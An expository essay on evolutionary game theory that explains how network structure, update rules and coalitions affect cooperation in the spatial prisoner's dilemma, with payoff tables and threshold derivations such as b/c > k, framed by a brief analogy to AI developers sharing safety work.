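# Coalitions in the spatial prisoner's dilemma, and what they imply for AI developers sharing safety work

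## The game, the network and the rule for changing strategy

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a family of mathematical models in which players who could gain by exploiting one another meet only a fixed set of neighbours. Biologists, economists and physicists use these models to study how helping others can persist among self-interested players when it leaves the helper worse off. The oldest question about the models is whether cooperators can take over when players deal only with their neighbours. A newer question is whether the outcome changes when neighbours can sometimes decide together, as a small coalition, instead of each choosing alone. Companies that develop AI may face a roughly similar choice when they consider sharing safety work with competitors, although there are only a handful of them and they can talk to each other directly.

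To answer either question, one must first specify the game, the network and the rule by which players change strategy. One must also define "take over", which is easy to overlook.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive the reward, R, and two defectors each receive the punishment, P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives the temptation, T, and the cooperator the sucker's payoff, S. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, define the game by the ranking T > R > P > S. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Because R exceeds P, two defectors would each have done better if both had cooperated.

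Much of the theory uses a simpler version, the donation game. A cooperator gives its neighbour a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b greater than c, while a defector gives nothing and bears no cost. The table converts one notation into the other. Its last column shows the numbers that *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses to introduce the general dilemma.

| Payoff | Situation | Donation game | b = 3, c = 1 | General example |
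|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | defect against a cooperator | b | 3 | 5 |
| R | both cooperate | b − c | 2 | 3 |
| P | both defect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | cooperate against a defector | −c | −1 | 0 |

The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting saves c, whoever the opponent is. In the general example, the same switch gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so no choice of b and c reproduces those payoffs. Taylor and Nowak show that this difference matters on networks. In their equations, the general game can settle into a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, or into a state where whichever strategy is common stays common, but the donation game can do neither. A threshold stated as a value of b/c therefore may not apply to a dilemma with other payoffs.

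Now put the players of a donation game in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and let x be the share who cooperate. A defector expects bx from an encounter and a cooperator expects bx − c. The benefit reaches both kinds of player at the same rate, so it cancels, and what remains is the cost that only cooperators pay. The standard model of such a population, the replicator equation, makes a strategy's share grow in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population average. For the donation game it reduces to

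dx/dt = −c x(1 − x),

which is negative for every mixture of the two strategies. The benefit b has dropped out altogether: help could be worth a thousand times what it costs and cooperators would decline just as fast. Any population that starts with some defectors ends with nothing else, as Roca and colleagues point out, and with b = 3 and c = 1 a population that began almost wholly cooperative sees its average payoff per encounter fall from nearly 2 to 0 on the way.

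### Networks

A network model does not assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone. Each node is a player, and a link joins two players who deal with each other. Linked players are called neighbours. A player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has. In a regular network, all players have the same degree.

The simplest regular network is the ring, a circle in which each player has one neighbour on either side, so that k = 2. In some papers the links extend further along the ring, which gives k = 4 or more. A square lattice is a grid, usually with opposite edges joined so that no player sits on a border. Each player has four neighbours if only the adjacent squares count and eight if the diagonal ones do too. The most connected network is the complete graph, in which every player is a neighbour of every other. This is the unstructured population described in the previous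 paragraphs.

Networks also differ in clustering, which measures how often a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, forming triangles. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, define a player's clustering coefficient as the number of links among its neighbours divided by the number there could be. The coefficient is zero on the ring with k = 2 and on the four-neighbour lattice. On the eight-neighbour lattice, 12 of the 28 possible links exist, which gives 3/7, and on a complete graph the coefficient is 1. Triangles also make the mathematics harder. Pair approximation tracks how often neighbouring pairs hold each combination of strategies and ignores longer-range correlations. It assumes the network has no triangles, as Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) note in their review, *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*.

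On a network, a player uses one strategy with all its neighbours and adds up the results. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives the total for a cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, as bi − ck, and the total for a defector with j cooperating neighbours as bj. On a four-neighbour lattice with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 4 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 8, while a defector with only one cooperating neighbour earns 3. So cooperators can earn more than defectors if they have more cooperating neighbours. But if that cooperator alone switched to defection, it would earn 12, and no player ever gains by cooperating while its neighbours' strategies stay the same. Which of these two facts determines the outcome depends on how players revise their strategies.

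### Update rules

The crudest rule in wide use is to imitate the best neighbour. Each player compares its latest payoff with its neighbours' and copies the strategy of the top earner, keeping its own if no neighbour did better. Chance usually affects only the starting positions. Martin Nowak and Robert May used this rule in their 1992 lattice model, in which clusters of cooperators survived among defectors.

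Under noisy pairwise imitation, which physicists call the Fermi rule, a player picks one neighbour at random and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's and β is the strength of selection. If the neighbour is one unit ahead, the probability is about 0.73 at β = 1 and about 0.52, barely above one half, at β = 0.1. Players sometimes copy a neighbour who is doing worse.

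Death-birth updating removes a random player, whose neighbours then compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. Fitness is a constant baseline plus the payoff from the game, and selection is weak when the payoff is a small part of that sum. The model applies equally well to a player who drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, with more successful neighbours more likely to be copied.

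Birth-death updating reverses the order. A player is chosen from the whole population to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen neighbour. All players therefore compete to reproduce, whereas under death-birth updating only the neighbours of a vacant site compete to fill it.

Under best response, a player does not copy a neighbour but adopts whichever strategy would give it the highest payoff against its neighbours' current strategies. In a donation game that is always defection, on any network, because defecting saves ck and doesn't change what the neighbours contribute. Szabó and Fáth also note that a best-responding player can bring back a strategy that has died out, while an imitating player cannot because it has nobody to copy it from. A population of pure cooperators therefore keeps cooperating under imitation, as long as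 no one makes a mistake, but switches to defection under best response.

Papers use the names of these rules inconsistently. Roca and colleagues use "death-birth" for a version in which the updating player's own strategy competes alongside its neighbours' strategies. Ohtsuki and colleagues call that version "imitation" and derive a different critical ratio for it.

The choice of rule for changing strategy generally matters little on a complete graph, according to Roca and colleagues, but becomes crucial on structured networks. The supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues compares death-birth and birth-death updating, which differ only in the order of two steps. They produce almost the same dynamics in an unstructured population, but on a regular network with weak selection, death-birth updating favours cooperators once b/c exceeds k, while birth-death updating never favours them. Anyone who wants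 to apply these models to a real group of players therefore needs to know how its members change their minds, as well as who deals with whom. Szabó and Fáth observe that players might also learn from a different set of others than the ones they deal with, although most models use a single network for both.

### Three meanings of success

Papers report that cooperation "emerges" or "evolves" on some network, and they do not all mean the same thing.

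Sometimes the claim is that cooperators survive, meaning that some players still cooperate after a long time. Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty (2026) use this meaning in *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*. They simulate a ring of 100 players, half of them cooperators at the start, for 10,000 updates, and average the final share of cooperators over 500 runs. Final shares of 0.2 and 0.9 would both count as success under this meaning.

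A second group of papers is about whether selection favours cooperators. The process starts with one cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors, and the fixation probability is the chance that the whole population ends up cooperating. If payoffs had no influence, each of the N players' strategies would be equally likely to spread to everyone, so this probability would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation, in this sense, when the fixation probability is above 1/N.

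That is a low standard. With 100 players it is 0.01, and Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations of that size under weak selection gave fixation probabilities close to 0.01 on both sides of the threshold, with each estimate based on a million runs. Even a cooperator whom selection "favours" dies out in roughly 99 runs out of 100. A small edge over chance is the right thing to look for when studying evolution over long periods, in which new mutants repeatedly appear, but it is much less informative about what one particular group of players will do.

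*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) uses a variant of this test, in which a strategy is favoured over its rival when its fixation probability is the larger of the two. The two tests agree for the donation game under death-birth updating on large regular networks with weak selection, but in other games a strategy can pass one and fail the other. Neither test fully ranks networks. The value of b/c at which cooperators' fixation probability begins to exceed 1/N does not show how far it exceeds 1/N beyond that point, so *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns that this critical ratio is not enough to compare two population structures.

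The most demanding meaning is that cooperators take over the whole population permanently. In a finite population of imitators without mutation, all-cooperate and all-defect are the only states the population cannot leave. It must eventually reach one of them, but this can take a very long time. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with death-birth updating on a lattice of 100 by 100 players, where R = 1, T = 1.7 and S = P = 0. With selection strength 0.01, the population drifts and quickly becomes uniform. At 0.1, with everything else unchanged, cooperators and defectors persist side by side in shifting patches.

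This makes averages easy to misread. Wang and colleagues note that the fixation probability equals the average final share of cooperators over many runs. An average of 0.3 could come from a population in which three players in ten cooperate, or from ten populations, three with only cooperators and seven with none.

Whether cooperators can take over when players deal only with their neighbours depends on which of these meanings of "take over" is intended. Under death-birth updating with b/c above the degree, selection favours cooperators, but a lone cooperator nearly always disappears. If players best-respond individually, cooperators do not survive. In the coalition model of Das Bairagya and colleagues, cooperators can survive at a substantial share but never take over permanently as long as players sometimes revise alone, because a player revising alone always defects. The term "critical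 ratio" is ambiguous in a similar way, since some authors use it for the value of b/c above which cooperation survives and others for the value above which selection favours it.

### Deciding together

In these models, a coalition is a connected set of players who choose their strategies jointly for one decision. Its members need not choose to cooperate; as Das Bairagya and colleagues write, "collaboration does not necessarily imply cooperation". Their coalitions make a coalitional better response, which is a joint change of strategy that leaves no member worse off and at least one better off. If several such changes exist, the coalition picks one at random, and if none exists, its members keep their current strategies.

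A small calculation shows why the distinction is needed. Suppose everyone on a ring cooperates, with b = 1.5 and c = 1. Each player receives 3 and pays 2, for a net payoff of 1. Now suppose two neighbours choose their strategies together. If both defect, each loses the other's contribution but still receives 1.5 from its other neighbour and pays nothing. Since 1.5 is more than 1, they agree to defect. With b = 3, defecting together would lower each player's payoff from 4 to 3, so they would continue to cooperate.

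Each member of such a coalition has a veto, so nobody makes a sacrifice for the rest, and the members do not try to maximise their total payoff. This differs from group selection, in which groups that do well displace groups that do badly. The coalition does not need reputation or repeated dealings, because the gain is immediate. It does require that talking uses no time or resources and that members carry out the joint move they have chosen, conditions that real negotiators often lack. The commitment is also brief, because a player who has just agreed to cooperate may be the next to revise their strategy alone, and will then defect.

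Das Bairagya and colleagues combine coalitions with best response, not with imitation or death-birth updating. Imitation would need a rule for comparing payoffs between members of different coalitions, and for death-birth updating there is no single obvious way for a coalition to reproduce or choose whom it replaces. The decision is reasonable, but it complicates any comparison of thresholds, because under death-birth updating the network alone sustains cooperation, even among players who never consult one another. When single players best-respond, the network alone doesn't help cooperators, so all the lasting cooperation in the coalition model comes from joint decisions.

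## Imitation on a lattice

Without joint decisions, a network can sustain cooperation only if its players revise their strategies by some rule other than best response. The best-known example is Nowak and May's 1992 model, which May went through again in his 1994 lecture *Necessity and Chance*.

The players sit on a square grid, one per site. Each is either a cooperator or a defector and remembers nothing of earlier rounds. In every round a player plays the eight players around it and also itself, and adds up the results. Two cooperators score R = 1 each, a defector scores T against a cooperator, with T above 1, and every other payoff is zero, so S = P = 0. All players then imitate their best neighbour at the same moment. (Nowak and May write b for the temptation. It has nothing to do with the benefit b of the donation game.)

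Two of these choices favour cooperators. Because S equals P, defecting against a defector gains nothing, so the game is only a borderline prisoner's dilemma, and no donation game has these payoffs. May reports that a small positive P leaves the patterns qualitatively the same. Playing against oneself matters more, since it gives every cooperator an extra point per round and a defector nothing. May justifies it by saying that a player may represent an organised group that holds a territory. He found the same general behaviour without self-interaction, but the thresholds change considerably.

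### Counting payoffs at a boundary

Suppose cooperators fill the upper half of the grid and defectors the lower half, with a straight boundary between them. There are then only four kinds of player.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Score with self-interaction | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator away from the boundary | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperator on the boundary | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Defector on the boundary | 3 | 3T | 3T |
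| Defector away from the boundary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defector on the boundary sees cooperators who score 6 and other defectors who score at most 3T. If T is below 2, the cooperators score higher, so the defector switches to cooperating. Every defector in its row is in the same position, so the whole row switches at once and the boundary moves down by one row.

With T between 2 and 3, the defectors on the boundary outscore the cooperators facing them, so they don't switch. The cooperators don't switch either, because each also has a neighbour one row further back who scores 9, which is more than the defectors' 3T. The boundary therefore stays where it is. Above T = 3, the defectors outscore that neighbour too, and the block of cooperators loses a row each round. Without self-interaction, the same comparisons give thresholds of 5/3 and 8/3, as Szabó and Fáth show.

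Cooperators on the boundary act against their own interest. At T = 1.5, each scores 6 but would score 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 if it alone defected. It keeps cooperating because it copies a player in a better position, whose score it cannot reach by cooperating.

Copying can also undo a defector's success. At T = 1.2, a single defector in a field of cooperators scores 9.6, more than anyone else, so all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors now mostly meet each other. Those at the corners of the block score 6, those on its sides score 3.6 and the one in the middle scores 0. Each of the outer eight has a cooperating neighbour that scores at least 7, so they all switch back. The middle player has only defectors to copy, so it is again the only defector, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

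When the temptation T is above 1.8, a large square block of defectors grows at its corners. A defector at a corner has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5T, which is then more than the 9 scored by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. As long as T is below 2, cooperators still gain ground along straight edges. Between these two values, May describes clusters of both kinds that grow, collide and break up without end, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for almost any starting arrangement.

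May derives a number very close to that from a special case. A single defector in an endless field of cooperators produces a symmetrical pattern that returns to a full square each time the number of rounds doubles, and in between it grows at the corners and erodes along the sides. Averaging the cooperators' share of the pattern over one such doubling gives

4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318,

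where s runs from 0 to 1 between one full square and the next. The approximation is crude, and May could not say why it also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts.

Cooperation survives, in the previous section's sense of the word. About a third of the players cooperate at any moment, and a site that holds a cooperator now may hold a defector a few rounds later.

### The clusters that last

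At temptations where straight boundaries no longer advance, any remaining cooperation must be in clusters that can persist. Segovia-Martin (2026) counted these clusters in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*. Each simulation had 10,000 players, half of them cooperating at the start. Players had eight neighbours each, did not play against themselves, and all copied their best-scoring neighbour simultaneously. One set of simulations ran on a square lattice and the other on a random regular network, where each player's eight neighbours are drawn at random and so are rarely neighbours of each other. Each combination of network and temptation had 1,000 runs of about 100 rounds.

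On the lattice, the share of cooperators was high up to about T = 1.55, then fell to 0.43 at 1.60, 0.21 at 1.65 and about 0.0002 at 1.67. On the random network, it was near 0.92 only up to T = 1.10, fell to 0.19 by 1.45, and stayed around 0.001 from 1.55 to 1.95. Cooperators therefore do far better on the lattice at moderate temptations and somewhat worse at high ones.

Above T = 5/3, every lasting cluster on the lattice was a solid rectangle of cooperators at least three players on each side. In a three-by-three block, the middle player scores 8, the side players 5 and the corner players 3, while the most successful defector outside scores 3T. All eight outer cooperators are neighbours of the middle player, so they keep copying it as long as 3T is below 8. In a two-by-two block, which has no middle player, each cooperator scores 3 and the defectors beside the block score 2T, so the block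 disappears once T passes 1.5.

Random networks contain almost no solid blocks, and the cooperators that survived on them typically formed a star, in which one cooperator, the hub, has eight cooperating neighbours with defectors beyond them. A pair of linked hubs with fourteen other cooperators around them was also common. Each outer member of a star scores only 1, less than the defectors next to it, but it copies the hub, which scores 8. An isolated star survives for any T below 8 but cannot grow.

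Segovia-Martin attributes the collapse to a failure to form these clusters, since they can withstand temptations much higher than those at which cooperation collapsed. A three-by-three block can still expand at T = 1.65. But at lower temptations, most cooperation grows out of irregular clusters, and from about T = 1.6 those stop expanding or fall apart before they become solid blocks. Stray cooperators make this worse by raising the scores of the defectors around a partly formed cluster.

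At a temptation of 1.65, 100 rounds are too few to tell whether the dozens of unfinished clusters are growing slowly. They may never merge, because Szabó and Fáth describe a permanent balance between advancing cooperators and advancing defectors for temptations between 1.6 and 5/3 without self-interaction. At higher temptations, the averages hide differences between runs. An average share of 0.0002 is about two cooperators in 10,000, but the smallest lasting cluster has nine, so at least three runs in four must have ended with no cooperators.

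The blocks and the stars both contain a cooperator who has no defecting neighbour. This is impossible on a complete graph with even one defector, because that defector is everyone's neighbour.

### Revising one at a time

A year after the original paper, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that the result depended on everyone revising at once. They allowed that seasons may synchronise reproduction in some organisms, but said that people and firms act at different times and often on old information. They repeated one of the 1992 experiments, which started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators, and reproduced its elaborate symmetrical pattern with simultaneous revision. When at most one player revised at a time, still copying the best scorer, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations.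 The same happened from any start that included at least one defector.

On a straight boundary at T = 1.9, with self-interaction, cooperators score 6 and the defectors facing them score 5.7, so a defector who gets a turn will switch. But if it switches alone, it has only three cooperating neighbours and scores 4. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and score 7.6, more than the 7 of the cooperators behind it, so it switches back at its next turn. The straight edges that cooperators relied on therefore no longer advance, while a defector at a corner still scores 9.5 and spreads.

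Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with a wider set of simulations. By May's account, they scattered the players irregularly, let less successful neighbours sometimes win a site, and had players revise their strategies in continuous time. The symmetrical patterns disappeared, but cooperators and defectors still coexisted over what May calls a broad band of temptations. He also argued that some real interactions are synchronised.

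Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), used the 1992 neighbourhood of eight players plus oneself, but had players revise one at a time and copy with some randomness. At each of the three noise levels they tried, cooperators died out once the temptation passed a threshold below 1.4. The shifting patterns between 1.8 and 2, and the constant share of 0.318 that goes with them, therefore need simultaneous revision, though coexistence at lower temptations does not. Huberman and Glance themselves found more cooperation when players revised one at a time but responded to out-of-date scores, and cooperation increased with the delay.

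### Noisy imitation

Later work mostly adopted the Fermi rule from the previous section, with a noise level K = 1/β in place of the strength of selection β. A player then copies a neighbour who is d points ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/K)). At K = 0.25, a player copies a neighbour who is one point ahead with probability 0.98 and mistakenly copies one who is a point behind with probability 0.02.

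Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) give the thresholds for this rule in *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates*, as a baseline for a different rule in which pairs of neighbours maximise their joint payoff. On a lattice with four neighbours, no self-interaction, S = 0 and K = 0.25, the whole population ends up cooperating if T is below 0.942. Cooperators and defectors coexist when T is between 0.942 and 1.074, and cooperators die out above 1.074.

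That band is only 0.13 wide, and nearly half of it lies outside the prisoner's dilemma, which requires T to be greater than R = 1. Within the dilemma, cooperators never take over, and they survive only if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is less than about 7 percent higher than the payoff for cooperating with it. In an unstructured population they would vanish as soon as T passed 1, so the lattice contributes only that 7 percent margin. Szabó and colleagues chose this noise level because it is close to the best one for cooperators under this rule, so changing it would not widen the margin much.

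A temptation of 1.074 can be converted to a benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, in the donation game. EvoLudo, an online tutorial by the biologist Christoph Hauert, rescales that game so that R = 1 and P = 0, which makes T equal to b/(b − c) and S slightly negative. Setting T to 1.074 gives a b/c of about 14.5. Cooperators in the donation game should need an even higher ratio to survive, because S is below zero. Under death-birth updating with weak selection, selection begins to favour cooperators on the same lattice at a ratio of only 4, but that is the threshold for being favoured, not for surviving.

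In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005), Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki found that on the four-neighbour lattice this threshold peaks near a noise level of K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as the noise goes to zero or infinity. A moderate number of mistakes therefore helps cooperators, and cooperation dies out throughout the dilemma if players never make mistakes.

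The kagome lattice also gives each player four neighbours, but every player belongs to two triangles, and neighbouring triangles share one corner. Cooperators do best there with no noise and survive up to T = 1.5. This limit comes from how cooperation spreads between triangles. Suppose A belongs to one triangle with two other cooperators and to a second with two defectors. Once one defector copies A, A has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3, while the remaining defector has two and scores 2T. If T is below 1.5, A scores more, so the remaining defector can copy A too, making the second triangle all cooperators.

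The table lists the temptation values at which cooperators die out under noisy imitation. Each player has four neighbours in all of these networks, and S and P are both zero or very nearly zero.

| Network | Self-interaction | Noise K | Cooperators die out above T = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | no | near 0 | 1 |
| Square lattice | no | 0.25 | 1.074 |
| Kagome lattice | no | near 0 | 1.5 |
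| Square lattice | yes | 0.5 | 1.664 |
| Square lattice | yes | 0.1 | 1.847 |

The last two rows come from Szabó and Tőke. Letting players play against themselves helps cooperation more than any change of network in the table. A claim that "the lattice" sustains cooperation up to some temptation therefore means little without the neighbourhood, the noise level and the treatment of self-interaction.

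### A game in which the lattice can hurt

Even the direction of the effect can change if the dilemma is milder. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Suppose clearing the road gives each driver 3 points and takes 2 points' worth of work, which they split if both dig. If both dig, each nets 2. If only one digs, that driver nets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither digs, both get nothing. Here S is greater than P, and a player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In a large unstructured population with these payoffs, half the players end up digging, because at that point diggers and shirkers both average 1.5.

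Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that putting the snowdrift game on a lattice can reduce cooperation below the unstructured level. *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011) attributes the difference from the prisoner's dilemma to the shape of the clusters. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma survive in large compact groups, but in the snowdrift game they form only thin filaments, because a player next to a cooperator gains by defecting and a player next to a defector gains by cooperating. Imitation works badly in such a game because it makes neighbours alike when they would earn more by being different. In 2010, Szabó and colleagues compared imitation with noisy best response in a game that pays only for mismatched choices. Players using noisy best response could reach the chessboard pattern that is best for everyone, but players who imitated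 could not.

*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models of the continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) still cites the finding as established. But it too depends on timing, at least when each player cooperates with some probability instead of always or never. In EvoLudo's example of that version, when all players revise at once, cooperation is about 10 percent on a lattice, whereas it would be 30 percent in an unstructured population. When players revise at different times, the lattice promotes cooperation again. Asynchronous revision therefore helps cooperators here, although it removed them from part of Nowak and May's range.

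*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) disputes that the benefit of a lattice is robust for the prisoner's dilemma itself. Another reason for doubt is that all the models above give every player the same rule for revising their strategy. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) reran the 1992 model, including self-interaction, with some players using other rules. Cooperation was much lower than when all players were imitators, whether or not the rules could spread between players. Cooperators on a lattice rely on their neighbours to copy success without considering whether copying would benefit them, and experiments have since tested whether people behave this way.

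## Death-birth updating and the number of neighbours

The lattice thresholds came mostly from simulations, and they shift with the noise, the neighbourhood and the timing of revisions. Death-birth updating gives a much tidier answer. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed in 2006 that, in a donation game on a large network where every player has k neighbours, weak selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

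"Favours" has its fixation meaning here: a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is above 1/N.

### Where the k comes from

The first step of the derivation is to calculate how much cooperators cluster when payoffs have no effect. The second is to check whether that much clustering is enough for selection to favour cooperation. These steps can be separated because selection is weak. Payoffs contribute only a small fraction w of fitness, so they change the overall share of cooperators, x, very slowly. The local arrangement of strategies changes with every replacement, whatever the payoffs, and settles long before x has changed much.

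Let q(C|C) be the chance that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q(C|D) the chance that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. Now count the links that join two cooperators. When a cooperator's offspring fills a defector's place, the newcomer has one cooperating neighbour for certain, namely its parent. The other k − 1 neighbours used to be neighbours of a defector, so each cooperates with probability q(C|D). The population therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) links between cooperators, on average. When a defector's offspring fills a cooperator's place, the parent is a defector, and the population loses (k − 1)q(C|C) such links. Without selection, the two kinds of replacement happen equally often, so clustering stops changing when

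1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) = (k − 1)q(C|C).

Among any k − 1 neighbours, in other words, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than a defector has. The two probabilities must also average out to x across the population, which gives

q(C|C) = (k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

Even when cooperators are very rare, about a third of a cooperator's neighbours on a four-neighbour lattice also cooperate. Most of these cooperating neighbours are its relatives.

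Now remove a random player, and suppose that a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours compete for the empty place. The removed player treated both of them alike, so its contribution cancels. Leaving it out, the cooperator's payoff is b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck and the defector's is b(k − 1)q(C|D). The cooperator has one extra cooperating neighbour and pays for k acts of help, so the difference is

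b − ck,

which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

Take a four-neighbour lattice on which half the players cooperate, with c = 1. Then q(C|C) is 2/3 and q(C|D) is 1/3.

| Competitor for the empty place | Cooperators among its other three neighbours | Payoff if b = 3 | Payoff if b = 4 | Payoff if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Defector | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If only a tenth of the players cooperate, the averages in the second column fall to 1.2 and 0.2, but they still differ by one, and the payoffs still tie at b = 4. With b = 5 and w = 0.01, the two competitors in the table have fitnesses of 1.05 and 1.04, so the cooperator would win a contest between them only about 50.2 percent of the time.

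The supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues turns this comparison into an equation for the whole population. For the donation game, with time measured so that each player is replaced about once per unit, it becomes

dx/dt = w (b − ck) x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1).

The corresponding equation for the unstructured population in the first section had −c in place of b − ck, and the benefit had dropped out. The benefit remains here because the network gives cooperators slightly more of it than defectors get. The sign is the same for every x, so selection favours the same strategy whatever the share of cooperators. The threshold therefore does not depend on how many cooperators there are at the start, provided they are scattered at random.

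Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their rule to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative can evolve if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is how closely the two are related. On a network, 1/k takes the place of r. A player with few neighbours is likely to be helping someone who shares its strategy by descent.

### Who competes with whom

The derivation relied on a cooperator and a defector competing for the same empty place. Under other update rules, different players compete, and the threshold changes or disappears. The ring is the simplest example, and it needs its own calculation because the equation above gives zero at k = 2. Suppose a long block of cooperators borders a long block of defectors.

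| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cooperator | 2 | 2b − 2c | 8 |
| Boundary cooperator | 1 | b − 2c | 3 |
| Boundary defector | 1 | b | 5 |
| Inner defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the boundary can move only when one of the two boundary players dies. If the boundary defector dies, the boundary cooperator and the inner defector compete for its place, with payoffs of 3 and 0. If the boundary cooperator dies, the inner cooperator and the boundary defector compete, with payoffs of 8 and 5. The payoff gap is b − 2c in both cases, so the cooperators tend to advance when b/c is above 2. The boundary defector earns more than the boundary cooperator, but the two never compete with each other for a place, which helps the cooperators.

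Under birth-death updating those two do compete. The boundary moves when one of them reproduces and its offspring replaces the other, so the comparison is 3 against 5. Raising the benefit doesn't close the gap, because each has one cooperating neighbour and only the cooperator gives up payoff to help others. At b = 100 the payoffs are 98 and 100. The same holds on networks with more neighbours. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. They therefore receive equal help on average, and the cooperator is worse off by ck.

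Pairwise comparison, which includes the Fermi rule, has the same problem, because a player compares its own payoff with that of one neighbour. No benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for weak selection to favour cooperation. In the previous section, cooperators survived on lattices under the Fermi rule, but at moderate noise, when selection is fairly strong. Weak selection is equivalent to very high noise, and the threshold temptation fell back to 1 as the noise grew.

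Imitation, as Ohtsuki and colleagues define it, lies in between. The revising player's own strategy competes alongside its neighbours', so a boundary defector on the ring now compares the boundary cooperator's payoff with the inner defector's and its own. With weak selection, it is more likely than chance to switch if the cooperator's payoff is above the average of the three. At b = 5 the cooperator has 3 and the average is 2.67, at b = 4 both are 2, and at b = 3 the cooperator has 1 and the average is 1.33. The threshold on the ring is therefore 4. In general it is k + 2, so it is 6 on the four-neighbour lattice.

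Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, proved these results for symmetric networks without using pair approximation. Their proofs compare a typical cooperator's expected payoff with the payoffs of players one or two steps away. Under death-birth updating, the cooperator must do better than players two steps away, because they compete with it to replace a shared neighbour. Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, it must do better than its immediate neighbours. Imitation combines the two comparisons, with weights k/(k + 2) on players two steps away and 2/(k + 2) on immediate neighbours.

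They also covered versions in which payoffs affect death instead of birth, and these show that the order of birth and death is not the deciding factor.

| Update rule | What payoffs decide | Selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | which neighbour fills an empty place | k |
| Birth-death, payoffs affecting death | which of the parent's neighbours dies | k |
| Imitation | whether a player keeps its strategy or copies one of its neighbours | k + 2 |
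| Birth-death | who in the whole population reproduces | no ratio is enough |
| Death-birth, payoffs affecting death | who in the whole population dies | no ratio is enough |
| Pairwise comparison | whether a player copies one chosen neighbour | no ratio is enough |

Cooperation does well when the neighbours of one site compete on payoff, and badly when the whole population does. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, found a similar pattern in selection between groups. They placed groups of players on a ring, let each group play against the groups on either side, and let the results affect which groups split and which died out. More cooperation evolved when this selection between groups was local.

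The reason birth-death updating is so unfavourable to cooperation is a little less settled than the result itself. Taylor, Day and Wild explain it in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007) by where the harm from extra competition falls. If a cooperator helps a neighbour to have more offspring under birth-death updating, those offspring displace the neighbour's neighbours, one of whom is the cooperator. Under death-birth updating, the harm falls one step further out. The usual version of this explanation is that help and competition cancel because both happen at the same distance. Allen and Nowak think this is incomplete, and point out that cooperation fails under birth-death updating even if players interact on one network and compete on another. Their own explanation, which can be seen on the ring, is that a cooperator's neighbours benefit from its help but the cooperator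 does not.

The exception they found is self-interaction. If a fraction s of a player's interactions are with itself, birth-death updating and pairwise comparison can favour cooperation in a large population once sb exceeds c. The player's own share of the benefit then exceeds the cost, so cooperating is no longer a sacrifice. This casts some doubt on the lattice models in which players also play against themselves, although those models do not use weak selection.

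### Small populations

The rule b/c > k assumes that the population is much larger than any player's neighbourhood. For a finite population of N players, the threshold under death-birth updating is

critical b/c = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

Taylor and colleagues derived this threshold for networks that look the same from every pair of players, and Yu-Ting Chen later proved it for every regular network. In a very large population, the threshold reduces to k, the number of neighbours.

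| Neighbours, k | N = 10 | N = 100 | Very large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.04 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.13 | 3 |
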